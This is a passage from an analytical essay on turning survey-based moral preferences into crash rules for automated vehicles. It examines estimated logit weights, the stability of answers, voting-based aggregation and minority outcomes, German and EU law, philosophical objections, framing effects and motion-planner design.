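A difference of 0 gives a 50% probability of choosing x, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Estimation reverses this calculation, so if 88 of 100 people choose x, the difference that fits best is ln(88/12), or about 2. When many tasks share the same attributes, software estimates the weights of all the attributes together in the same way.

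The formula contains only differences, so adding 5 to the weight of every age group would change nothing. The size of the weights also depends on how erratic the answers are. If participants get tired and only 70 of the 100 choose x, the estimated difference falls to 0.85, although nobody's values have changed. It is therefore risky to compare weights from different models.

### The estimated ethical goal function

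Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant completed 24 online tasks drawn from a pool of 12 critical and 18 non-critical ones. Each task described two actions by their levels on six attributes and offered a third option in which the vehicle took no action. Both actions caused a severe injury or a death in critical tasks, and a minor injury or none in non-critical tasks. The researchers never paired a severe outcome with a minor one, because participants would then have consistently avoided the severe harm and shown little about how they weighed the other attributes.

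This produced 837 critical and 1,251 non-critical choices, from which they estimated two sets of weights. A lower weight makes an action less attractive.

| Attribute and its levels, in order | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: none, minor injury, severe injury, death | –, –, 0.45, −0.70 | 1.09, −0.03, –, – |
| Psychological harm: none, low, moderate, severe trauma | –, –, −0.99, −1.54 | 0.02, −0.19, −0.53, −1.99 |
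| Responsibility of the person harmed: full, partial, none, victim of external factors | 0.00, −1.40, −1.89, −1.47 | −0.23, −0.34, −0.72, −0.91 |
| Fair innings: over 80, aged 50–70, aged 20–49, child | 0.00, −0.33, −1.77, −1.30 | −0.48, −0.29, −0.63, −0.80 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action: legal, minor, moderate, severe violation | 0.00, −1.71, −1.24, −1.87 | 0.02, −0.58, −0.65, −0.99 |
| Environmental harm: minimal, low, moderate, high | 0.00, 0.49, −0.41, −0.60 | −0.34, −0.32, −0.54, −1.00 |

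Every critical action caused either a severe injury or a death, so only the difference of 1.15 between their weights matters. The positive weight for a severe injury does not mean that participants liked severe injuries.

Gros and colleagues conclude that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake, since harming a person with no responsibility scores −1.89 in critical scenarios and −0.72 in non-critical ones. That may be right, but part of the gap could arise because participants answered the critical tasks more consistently.

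### A death that scores better than an injury

Suppose one path severely injures a 30-year-old on a crosswalk, who has done nothing wrong and suffers moderate distress. The other path kills an 85-year-old who ran into the road without looking, and the death leaves the family with severe trauma. Both paths are legal and cause minimal environmental harm. Using the critical weights,

V(injury) = 0.45 − 0.99 − 1.89 − 1.77 = −4.20

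V(death) = −0.70 − 1.54 + 0 + 0 = −2.24

The difference is 1.96, so the model predicts about an 88% chance that a participant would choose the death. This estimate leaves out the constants, which capture any tendency to pick the first or the second action listed. Including them would change it to 84% or 90%, depending on which action came first.

Death instead of severe injury lowers the score by 1.15, and severe trauma instead of moderate distress lowers it by 0.55, for a total of 1.70. But the 85-year-old's responsibility is worth 1.89 and the age difference 1.77, so either alone would outweigh the death and the trauma together. A weighted sum allows this because enough weight on one attribute can compensate for any loss on another. Gros and colleagues add a rule that puts physical harm first, but it would not change the result because it places severe injury and death in the same group.

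It is doubtful whether participants would endorse this decision. When asked which attributes a vehicle should always consider, all of them named physical harm, while 15% named moral responsibility and 10% named fair innings. Many questioned whether people who are more to blame should suffer worse injuries. But some described letting a person over 80 die to spare a child a lifetime of post-traumatic stress disorder, so at least a few might accept the decision. Gros and colleagues plan to show people the model's decisions and the reasons for them, which would test this directly.

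Several participants said that responsibility matters less when the person is a child, but the formula is a weighted sum, so it gives a child who runs into the road the same discount for blame as an adult. If the choice is between killing that child and killing a blameless 85-year-old, with severe trauma either way, the child's death scores −3.54 and the 85-year-old's −4.13, and the model predicts that 64% would choose to kill the child. Researchers could add a separate weight for the combination of childhood and blame, but they would need more data to estimate it.

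### How far to trust the individual weights

If the adult in the crosswalk story is 30 and whoever the vehicle hits will die, everything except age cancels out, and the formula ranks hitting the child (−1.30) as better than hitting the adult (−1.77). This contradicts the Moral Machine, the Swedish survey and the virtual-reality studies, in which people strongly protected children.

The reversal is probably due to chance. The two weights have standard errors of about 0.65 and their estimates have a correlation of 0.82, so their difference of 0.47 has a standard error of about 0.39. That is too large to tell which of the two the participants would rather protect. Three other attributes are also out of order. A moderate traffic violation scores better than a minor one, low environmental harm scores better than minimal harm, and harming someone put in the vehicle's path by external factors, such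 as a push, scores better than harming someone on a crosswalk.

Gros and colleagues also report odd baselines. They state that the first level of each attribute is a baseline with a weight of 0. A fixed baseline has no standard error, but their critical table gives full responsibility a weight of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.53. In the non-critical table, the first levels are not 0. The parameter counts they report (23 and 25, including three constants) match a model that estimates a separate weight for every level. They test whether each weight differs from 0, which means little without a fixed baseline. Testing whether two levels differ from each other would be more useful.

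Some correlations are very strong, such as 0.87 between severe trauma and full responsibility. Gros and colleagues take these as signs that participants link the correlated attributes in their moral thinking, though they allow that the design of the scenarios may have produced some of them. Design seems the better explanation, because the figures appear to be correlations between the estimates, and two estimates become correlated when the tasks do not vary the attributes independently enough to separate their effects.

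Each of the 12 critical tasks shows how participants split between two actions. From these 12 splits, the model has to estimate 14 differences between levels: one for physical harm, one for psychological harm and three for each of the other four attributes. Twelve numbers cannot determine 14 unknowns. The only other information is how often participants chose neither action. This happened in 72 of the 2,088 choices across both kinds of task, so some of the critical weights depend on the handful of people who chose neither.

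### What an accuracy of 63.8% means

To test the models, Gros and colleagues removed or merged the most problematic levels, which left about 14 parameters in each. They then divided the choices into five parts and predicted each part using weights estimated from the other four. On average, the reduced models predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions correctly, with results between 57.5% and 66.6%. The weights in the table come from the full models, so this accuracy does not apply to them directly.

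The researchers use random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, as their baseline. A more demanding comparison is to predict each answer by copying another randomly chosen participant's answer to the same task. The accuracy of this method can be estimated from the study's measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was 0.29, so if the two actions were about equally popular overall, two participants would agree on a task roughly 64% of the time. Copying would then work about as well as the model.

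Predicting the majority's answer in every task would be right in between 64% and 77% of cases. No model that makes the same prediction for everyone can do better, so the modest accuracy partly reflects disagreement among participants, not only a fault in the weights.

Unlike a list of popular answers, a set of weights can be used to predict choices in new situations, but the test did not examine this. The five parts contained 417 or 418 choices each, which suggests that the researchers divided the data by individual choice, so the same 30 tasks would have appeared in both the estimation and the test. They could instead hold back whole tasks and check how well the weights predict the answers to them.

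Rho-squared, the measure of fit, is 0.43 for critical scenarios and 0.46 for non-critical ones. These values are high partly because the full model is compared with one that treats all three options as equally likely, although participants almost never chose the third. A model that treated the third option as rare and the two actions as equally likely would already reach about 0.26.

### Choosing the next question from the last answer

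If there are too few tasks to separate the attributes, researchers can ask more questions, but participants get tired. Adaptive questioning tries to learn more from each answer by choosing the next question based on the previous answers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much extra risk of death a participant would impose on the adult at the crosswalk to spare the child, and the answer lies between 0 and 80 percentage points. The researcher first asks about 40 points, then about 60 if the participant accepts or 20 if she refuses. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after five questions it is 2.5 points wide. Five questions at random values would leave a range about 23 points wide on average.

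With several attributes, the same idea applies to sets of weights. The method that Johnston and colleagues tested keeps every set of weights consistent with the answers so far. It then selects the next question whose least helpful answer would still allow a good recommendation. Participants may say that they are indifferent, and the method tolerates some inconsistency, allowing more as the number of questions grows.

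Johnston and colleagues had 193 online workers compare policies for allocating hospital beds to COVID-19 patients. Each answered a set of adaptive questions and a set of random ones, then chose between the policies the software recommended based on each set. The adaptive questions did 21% better on this test. This is a stronger test than predicting more answers to the same kind of question, because participants judged the resulting policy.

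The method can go badly wrong if people change their minds. Suppose the participant in the example refuses 40 points, then decides after more thought that 70 would be acceptable. All the remaining questions are about values below 40. She accepts every one, so the researcher concludes that her limit is just under 40.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated problems of this kind in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They identify three assumptions behind adaptive questioning: that preferences are stable and do not depend on question order, that the researcher has chosen the right type of model, and that answers contain little noise. When simulated respondents changed their preferences drastically and there were many attributes, adaptive questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse. Adaptive questions also lost their advantage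 when respondents followed a branching set of rules but the researcher fitted a weighted sum. With few attributes, one of the two adaptive methods recovered well after preferences changed, and it also worked when respondents were inconsistent only on close calls.

These results come from artificial respondents, so they show what could happen rather than how often it does. Whether adaptive questioning suits surveys about automated vehicles depends on how stable people's answers are.

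### Asking the same people again

Gros and colleagues included a repeated task but report no result for it. As evidence of consistency, they mention that participants switched between the first and second action in 56% of consecutive tasks. This shows that participants were not clicking the same button throughout, but someone choosing at random would also switch about half the time. Some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

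The best evidence on repeated answers comes from decisions about kidney transplants. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in attributes such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and attributes changed so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

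The researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that matched his or her more common answer, so the minimum is 50%. In their second study, with 52 participants, stability averaged above 99% for three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for three controversial ones. Only five participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations suggests that a participant who judged a controversial pair twice would give different answers 17% to 20% of the time.

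Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a similar result for dilemmas in which some people must die to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8% to 20% of participants in that study switched between saying that someone should make the sacrifice and saying they should not. Those dilemmas resemble the crosswalk story more than the kidney questions do, but the kidney questions are more like choice experiments because they compare two options described by several attributes.

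Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of unstable answers. In the second kidney study, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over those that matched it. Answers were least stable when the participant's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the logit model predicts, because random error can more easily outweigh a small difference in value.

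Unstable answers are a problem for adaptive questioning, which seeks out close calls because they reveal the most about a person's weights. Close calls are also the questions that person is least likely to answer the same way a week later.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person from different sessions matched on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people matched on 73%. These figures alone don't show how consistent people are, because 60 answers are not enough to pin down a model. When the researchers ran the same test on an artificial respondent who always followed the same rules, its models matched only 89% of the time. Roughly half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore remain even if that person were perfectly consistent.

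Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions. They deviated from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The people who dropped out may have been less careful, so answers could be less stable in an ordinary sample.

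Instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's answers had error rates 11 to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and estimated models were both unstable than for the other groups. Predictions for these 153 also tended to get worse as more questions separated the training data from the answers being predicted. This instability appeared within about eight days. Vehicles stay on the road for years, and no study has followed the same participants for nearly that long.

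### Random error, framing and a change of mind

An answer can change for three reasons, and the logit error term represents only one of them. Suppose 100 people say on three days whether a vehicle should spare the child at the crosswalk, and the question has the same wording on the first and third days.

| Cause of the change | Spare the child, day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Who switches between days 1 and 2 |
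|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 80 | 80 | 80 | About 16 in each direction |
| New wording on day 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 20 in the same direction |
| A change of mind after day 1 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 in the same direction |

In the first row, each person has an 80% chance of choosing the child on any given day. The errors mostly cancel out in a large sample. They shrink all the weights but leave their ratios roughly unchanged.

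Framing moves people in the same direction, so its effects do not cancel out. Demaree-Cotton found that framing shifts moral judgments by an average of 20 percentage points. If a wording lowers support by that much, from 60% to 40%, it lowers the difference in value by 0.81. On the scale of Gros and colleagues' critical weights, this would be about 70% of the difference between a severe injury and a death. If every participant reads the same wording, the model assigns the shift to whichever attributes the wording favours, and a larger sample only makes the biased weights look more precise.

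A change of mind alters the weights themselves. Someone might give age a weight of 2 before thinking about it and 0 afterwards. Averaging her sessions would produce a weight of 1, which she never held. Keswani and colleagues argue that a machine should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention, but it is often impossible to tell these apart from choices alone. Their most stable participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired and begun to take shortcuts, and either would produce the third row of the table.

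The survey itself can also change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) summarises research showing that making a choice can alter a person's preferences, mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. Few people have a settled view on whom a vehicle with failed brakes should hit, so some may form one during the questionnaire. That view would still have some value, but a different set of cases might have led them to a different one.

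Researchers can find out more by showing participants where they contradicted themselves and asking which answer they stand by and why. Keswani and colleagues also recommend collecting reasons along with choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) takes a related approach, using the kidney data of Boerstler and colleagues to test models based on the decision rules that people report using.

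### What a forced choice treats as noise

An unstable answer may also come from a conflict that the person cannot resolve. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes such conflict from indifference. Someone may be torn between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers, but not care whether they save an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If they have to pick, they may answer arbitrarily in both cases. The logit model represents both cases as a small difference in value, which leaves the choice to random error.

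In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. An "undecided" answer is informative because it shows that the competing considerations are closely matched or that none of them matters much. The third option in the Dutch study meant that the vehicle would take no action, so a participant who was torn between the two actions could not say so without choosing an outcome.

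Flanigan and Si also describe priorities about the whole pattern of a machine's decisions, which no single choice can express. In the wheelchair story, a participant may not mind which pedestrian gets more room on one street, but may object if vehicles everywhere always give less room to the person in the wheelchair. Her answer to any one scenario would depend on what the vehicle does in all the others, which the question does not mention. Repeating the question or choosing questions adaptively would not help, so the researcher would have to ask about the policy directly.

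## Combining people's answers and deciding which may count

A vehicle can follow only one rule at the crosswalk, so researchers have to combine people's survey answers. Gros and colleagues pooled everyone's choices and estimated a single set of weights. The main alternative is to estimate each person's weights first and then combine them, which at least shows who disagrees with whom.

### A vote among models of voters

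Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built a system of this kind from 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). It works in four steps.

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome has 23 features, mostly counts of the different types of victim.
2. Software estimates a vector of weights βᵢ for each voter i. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(βᵢ · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a close relative of the logit model.
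3. The software averages the vectors of all N voters: β̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ βᵢ. It does this in advance, because a vehicle with failed brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
4. In an emergency, the vehicle applies a voting rule to the options it has, using the averaged model. Noothigattu and colleagues reserve this step for cases that neither engineering nor the law can resolve.

The choice of voting rule in the last step makes little difference. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with a model of this type, the option with the highest score β̄ · x would be a winner under almost any rule that treats all options and voters alike and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings. The vehicle therefore only has to compute a weighted sum for each option, and the result depends mainly on the averaging in step 3.

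The researchers tested the averaging on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing the option the averaged model chose with the one the individual voter models would have elected. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This comparison doesn't measure how well the voter models represent the voters themselves. Each model was fitted to only about 14 choices, and with 23 features, many different sets of weights will usually fit 14 answers perfectly. In simulations with ten features, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100.

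Averaging also gives some voters more influence than others. If one voter's weight for sparing the child is 4 and three others' weights are −1, the average is +0.25, so the vehicle spares the child even though three of the four voters would spare the adult. That might be fair if the first voter cared four times as much. But estimated weights are also larger for people who answer more consistently, so some voters may have more influence only because they were less tired.

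### When the same people always lose

With two options, the election among voter models is a simple majority vote, so averaging the models gave the same choice as the modelled majority in about 98% of dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted this result. Following the majority is harmless if everyone is occasionally in the minority, but it can be harmful if the same people always are.

Suppose 60 of 100 people care only about age and want to protect the younger pedestrian, while the other 40 care only about legality. The two groups disagree whenever the younger pedestrian is the one breaking the law. The table shows three such cases, with the gaps in age and legality on a scale from 0 to 1.

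| Age gap | Legality gap | Vote on each case | Averaged weights (0.6 for age, 0.4 for legality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Younger, 60 to 40 | Younger, 0.54 to 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Younger, 60 to 40 | Younger, 0.30 to 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Younger, 60 to 40 | Older, 0.36 to 0.12 |

If people vote on each case, the 40 lose every dispute, however many there are. If their weights are averaged with everyone else's, the 40 win the last dispute, where the two pedestrians are close in age but one has seriously broken the rules. They win it only because the gaps can vary in degree. If every gap were either 0 or 1, the averaged weights would also favour the majority in every dispute.

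Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how much a minority can expect from averaging. They assume two groups, each unanimous, whose weight vectors have the same length, and dilemmas that vary evenly in all directions. The share of disputes that the minority wins is then

angle(θ_C, θ_A) / angle(θ_D, θ_A)

where θ_A is the majority's weight vector, θ_D the minority's and θ_C the average. The formula gives these shares:

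| Size of the minority | Groups disagree on a third of decisions | On half | On five sixths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 26% |
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 6% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If they disagree about everything, the minority wins nothing. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't disappear when opinions vary within groups, as they always do in real groups.

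All this assumes that people answer honestly. In the example, the 60 could pretend that they want to protect people who cross illegally. If they report a weight of 0.745 for age and −0.667 for legality, and the 40 answer truthfully, the average weight for age is 0.6 × 0.745 = 0.447 and the average for legality is 0.6 × (−0.667) + 0.4 × 1 = 0. Legality then has no effect on the decision, and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens in every stable outcome, one where neither group could gain by changing its report. No stable outcome exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. Moral Machine players had little reason to lie, but people would have more reason if a ministry had promised to turn their survey answers into a regulation.

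Other ways of combining the weights have their own drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight gives 1 for age and 0 for legality in the example, so the majority wins everything even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person drawn at random gives the minority its full 40% on average, and nobody gains by lying. But if one draw settles the rule for all vehicles, the whole fleet has a 40% chance of ignoring what most people want. If there is a new draw in every emergency, nobody on the crosswalk can know which rule applies. Feffer and colleagues don't endorse any of these mechanisms and would rather see the groups talk to each other.

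Discussion may help, but it won't always produce agreement, and no formula can establish whether a permanent minority should sometimes win. Democracies usually deal with this by preventing majorities from deciding some matters.

### Preferences that the law excludes

The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules for automated vehicles. They put protecting human life first, so a vehicle should accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The rules strictly prohibit any distinction between people in an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission thought that the answer to a genuine dilemma between one life and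 another depends too much on the specific situation to be standardised.

Germany wrote part of this into law in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular operation. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk whatever the vehicle does, the system may not weight them by personal characteristics. The German parliament's research service lists the equipment required by this section among the conditions for an operating permit.

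The table compares these rules with the effects that Awad and colleagues found in the Moral Machine.

| Preference | Effect among players | Commission, 2017 | German law, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Required | Required |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Allowed as a general aim, without offsetting victims | Reduce harm; no rule on numbers |
| Young over old | 0.49 | Prohibited | Prohibited |
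| People crossing legally | 0.35 | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

German law therefore forbids using the players' third-strongest preference as a rule for crashes, so the voting system built on their choices could not legally be used there without changes. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives.

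The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, similarly ban weighting lives by personal characteristics. They also prohibit a vehicle from prioritizing the protection of people inside it over that of people outside. This appears to rule out the "save the occupants" setting that some British and Japanese respondents wanted to buy.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't list attributes that a vehicle must ignore. In the summer of 2025, the Department for Transport was still collecting evidence on what the statement should contain.

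The German ban applies only when lives are unavoidably at risk, so it doesn't stop a vehicle from giving a pedestrian in a wheelchair more room on an ordinary street. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help, for instance by slowing down. A vehicle there therefore has to recognise children while it can still brake for them, but must disregard their age once it is too late to brake.

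The commission's ban on using personal features applies less clearly to conduct, such as running a red light. Its examples of personal features are all traits, so a legislator who wants moral responsibility to count could probably argue that the ban doesn't cover conduct.

Removing one attribute may also change less than people expect. Under Gros and colleagues' critical weights, killing a careless 85-year-old scored better than severely injuring a blameless 30-year-old. Without fair innings, the age attribute, the death scores −2.24 and the injury −2.43, so the formula still selects the death. The injury scores better, at −0.54, only when responsibility is removed as well. A legislator who removes age because this decision looks wrong would have to check whether the decision has changed.

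### Whether survey results can show what is right

Some philosophers object to basing vehicles' decisions on people's answers at all, even where the law permits it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that this risks the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to be done from facts alone. Their example is the argument that few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical. This draws a moral conclusion from a description of how people behave, without the moral premise needed to connect them. Likewise, the fact that most people would spare the child doesn't imply that a vehicle should.

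Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed values, which would repair the argument, because people cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery. They also point out that the Moral Machine's designers left race out of their scenarios. A description of a culture's preferences would be incomplete without such a widespread prejudice. If the designers were instead looking for an ethical rule, they had already made an ethical judgment without asking anyone, and had no reason to limit such judgments to race.

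The objection is correct about surveys alone, but few people who want to use surveys need such a sweeping premise. They could assume only that, when several rules are compatible with everyone's rights, the people who will live under the rule should choose among them. This moral claim still needs a defence, but slavery is not a counterexample to it. Kim and colleagues also leave room for facts about what people value. In their view, ethical principles set the conditions an action must meet, and observation helps establish whether it meets them.

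The philosopher John Harris is much harsher about the Moral Machine, comparing it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking what people would like the answer to be. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) defend a role for such surveys against his criticism. Harris cites an 1884 English case, in which a court convicted shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate their cabin boy, as a sign that necessity doesn't excuse killing the innocent. Paulo and colleagues answer that the sailors acted in an immediate emergency, whereas a regulator writes a general rule for accidents that are bound to recur. They add that legislators can change the law, so a conflict with current law doesn't make a preference immoral.

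This defence doesn't explain what survey results are good for. One answer is that they are evidence of what is right, because individual mistakes cancel out in a large group. If each of 1,001 people independently had a 55% chance of judging a dilemma correctly, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to this kind of reasoning. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average was close to the truth, but that could be checked by weighing the ox, and there is no comparable way to check the answer to a moral question. The paper also argues that shared prejudice doesn't cancel out, and gives the example of hostility towards Roma, which is a majority view in parts of Europe.

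Surveys can also test whether people will accept a rule. Awad and colleagues suggest this use when they say that policymakers should at least know where the public disagrees with the experts. It avoids the is-ought problem, since a prediction about acceptance is a factual claim. But it requires a different question, because people often accept rules they wouldn't have chosen. A participant who would spare the child, for example, may not object to a vehicle that ignores age. To measure acceptance, researchers should describe a finished rule and ask whether people would object to it.

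The most defensible way to use people's answers is probably as one input to reflective equilibrium, Rawls's name for adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. A widespread judgment then has some weight but can be overridden. Paulo and colleagues refer to proposals for combining public morality with moral theory, and to the philosopher David Miller, who thinks a theory of justice should be judged partly by everyday beliefs about justice. They would discount a majority that votes against an identifiable minority, as when a population that is 70% elderly decides whether to save the old or the young. They also doubt that experts could simply decide instead, since philosophers' intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's.

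An automated vehicle's software contains value judgments even if nobody asks the public about them. *What should AI see?* gives the example of an image-recognition system that puts the probability of empty street at 60% and of a dog at 40%. The usual software picks the likelier answer, which amounts to treating both mistakes as equally bad, whether or not the engineer has thought about it. If overlooking a dog is twice as bad as seeing one that isn't there, the expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for reporting "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for reporting "dog", so the system should report a dog.

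### What the author of the question controls

Each of these uses assumes that there is a public preference to find, and framing effects make this less certain. Paulo and colleagues compare the results that Bigman and Gray obtained with different answer options:

| Answer options | Save the young | Treat young and old equally | Save more people | Treat the groups equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 96.1% | – | 99.6% | – |
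| Equality option that doesn't mention killing | 22.2% | 77.3% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Equality option that does | 38.8% | 61.1% | 81.6% | 17.9% |

The last row comes from a different sample. Suppose a parliament adopts any rule that gets three quarters of the answers. The first question would produce a rule to save the young, the second a rule to ignore age, and the third no rule about age. The first and third would produce a rule to save more people, but the second wouldn't. An official who knew these results could choose the rule by choosing the question, without falsifying any answers.

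Framing effects weaken the argument from large numbers most. That argument depends on people making mistakes independently, but everyone who answers the same questionnaire reads the same wording. If a misleading phrase reduces each person's chance of being right from 55% to 45%, a majority of 1,001 people will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

The way answers are combined also affects how much power the question's author has. If a new wording moves 11 of the 60 people who care about age into the group of 40 who care about legality, a case-by-case vote switches the winner of every dispute from the age group to the legality group. If the researcher instead averages the groups' weights, and the groups disagree on half of all decisions, the share of disputes the legality group wins rises from 37% to 51%. Averaging gives a stable minority less than its proportional share, but it is much harder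 to manipulate with a small change in wording.

A legislator could require a rule to win under several wordings of the survey question, drafted by people on different sides and published before anyone answers. "Ignore age" would have won a simple majority with either of Bigman and Gray's equality options, but it could not have won a forced choice, which doesn't offer it as an answer. The drafters would therefore first have to agree on whether to include equality among the answers. Using another survey to decide this would raise the same problem, because someone would have to choose which answers that survey offers.

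## Using the weights to choose a vehicle's path

Even if a legislator has approved a set of weights, engineers have to build it into the motion planner, the software that decides where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. Survey participants usually read the outcome of each action, but a planner has to predict it from what the vehicle's sensors detect.

### How a motion planner works

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that repeats four steps:

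1. Generate many possible paths from the vehicle's current position and speed, and estimate the risk that each path creates for every road user nearby. A path includes the speed at every point, so braking earlier makes it a different path.
2. Sort the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, such as a dangerous attempt to overtake a cyclist, is available only if there is nothing better.
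3. Calculate a cost for each path at the highest available level.
4. Follow the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then start again.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will probably go, and the planner uses this to calculate how likely each path is to end in a collision. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed:

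Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg vehicle travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the vehicle's by less than 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash data to estimate how likely a serious injury is at each change in speed.

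The cost normally combines risk, progress towards the destination and comfort. If no valid path is left, only risk counts. Moral weights can enter this cost in step 3 or influence the limit in step 2. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) puts them in a separate layer, so engineers can keep their existing planner. This layer scores candidate paths by reasons taken from interviews with experts.

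All of these designs need an explicit score. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no formula to put the weights into. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* therefore recommends combining learned components with a goal function that people can read.

Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* points out that a vehicle, unlike the person at the trolley switch, makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At the crosswalk, it might steer slightly to one side, get a better view of the child and then change its plan. A survey answer about the final outcome is little help in judging whether that first movement was worth the risk.

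### What the vehicle has to detect

To apply Gros and colleagues' weights, a vehicle must assign a level to each of the six attributes. It can estimate physical harm from speed and determine legality from a map and the traffic rules. The other four attributes are harder to estimate.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, expect object-recognition software to detect features such as height, age and whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet. Software can probably tell a small child from an adult, but the weights require much finer distinctions. In critical scenarios, the weight is −1.77 for someone aged 20 to 49 and −0.33 for someone aged 50 to 70. Mistaking a 50-year-old for a 49-year-old would therefore change the score by 1.44, more than the 1.15 difference between a severe injury and a death.

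To assign responsibility, Geisslinger and colleagues calculate the area each road user could reach physically and without breaking traffic rules. If a collision would happen outside this area, the planner can assign responsibility to that person. This method can identify a pedestrian who steps out illegally, but it can't determine why they did so. They acknowledge the difference between someone who runs into the road carelessly and someone who is fleeing for their life.

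Gros and colleagues' weights depend on that difference. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that a pedestrian ran out without looking (a weight of 0.00) and a 40% chance that somebody pushed them (−1.47). The average weight is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1.47) = −0.59. Software that accepted the more likely explanation would use 0.00 and ignore the chance that the pedestrian was pushed.

Psychological harm is even harder to measure, because much of it occurs later and to people who aren't at the scene. If a planner simply assumed severe trauma after every death and moderate distress after every severe injury, it would not be measuring psychological harm, and the attribute would only widen the gap between death and severe injury from 1.15 to 1.70.

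The formula also doesn't account for the number of people hurt. Adding up the victims' scores would make the result depend on an arbitrary zero point. With severe trauma in every case, the death of a blameless 30-year-old on the crosswalk scores −5.90, and the death of an 85-year-old who ran out scores −2.24. Two such 85-year-olds would total −4.48, so the vehicle would spare the 30-year-old. Subtracting 2 from the score of every option in the critical tasks, including those with a severe injury, would not change any predicted survey answer, because the predictions depend only on differences between options' scores. But the totals would become −7.90 for the 30-year-old and −8.48 for the two 85-year-olds, so the vehicle would spare the 85-year-olds.

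### The two-stage rule and its boundary

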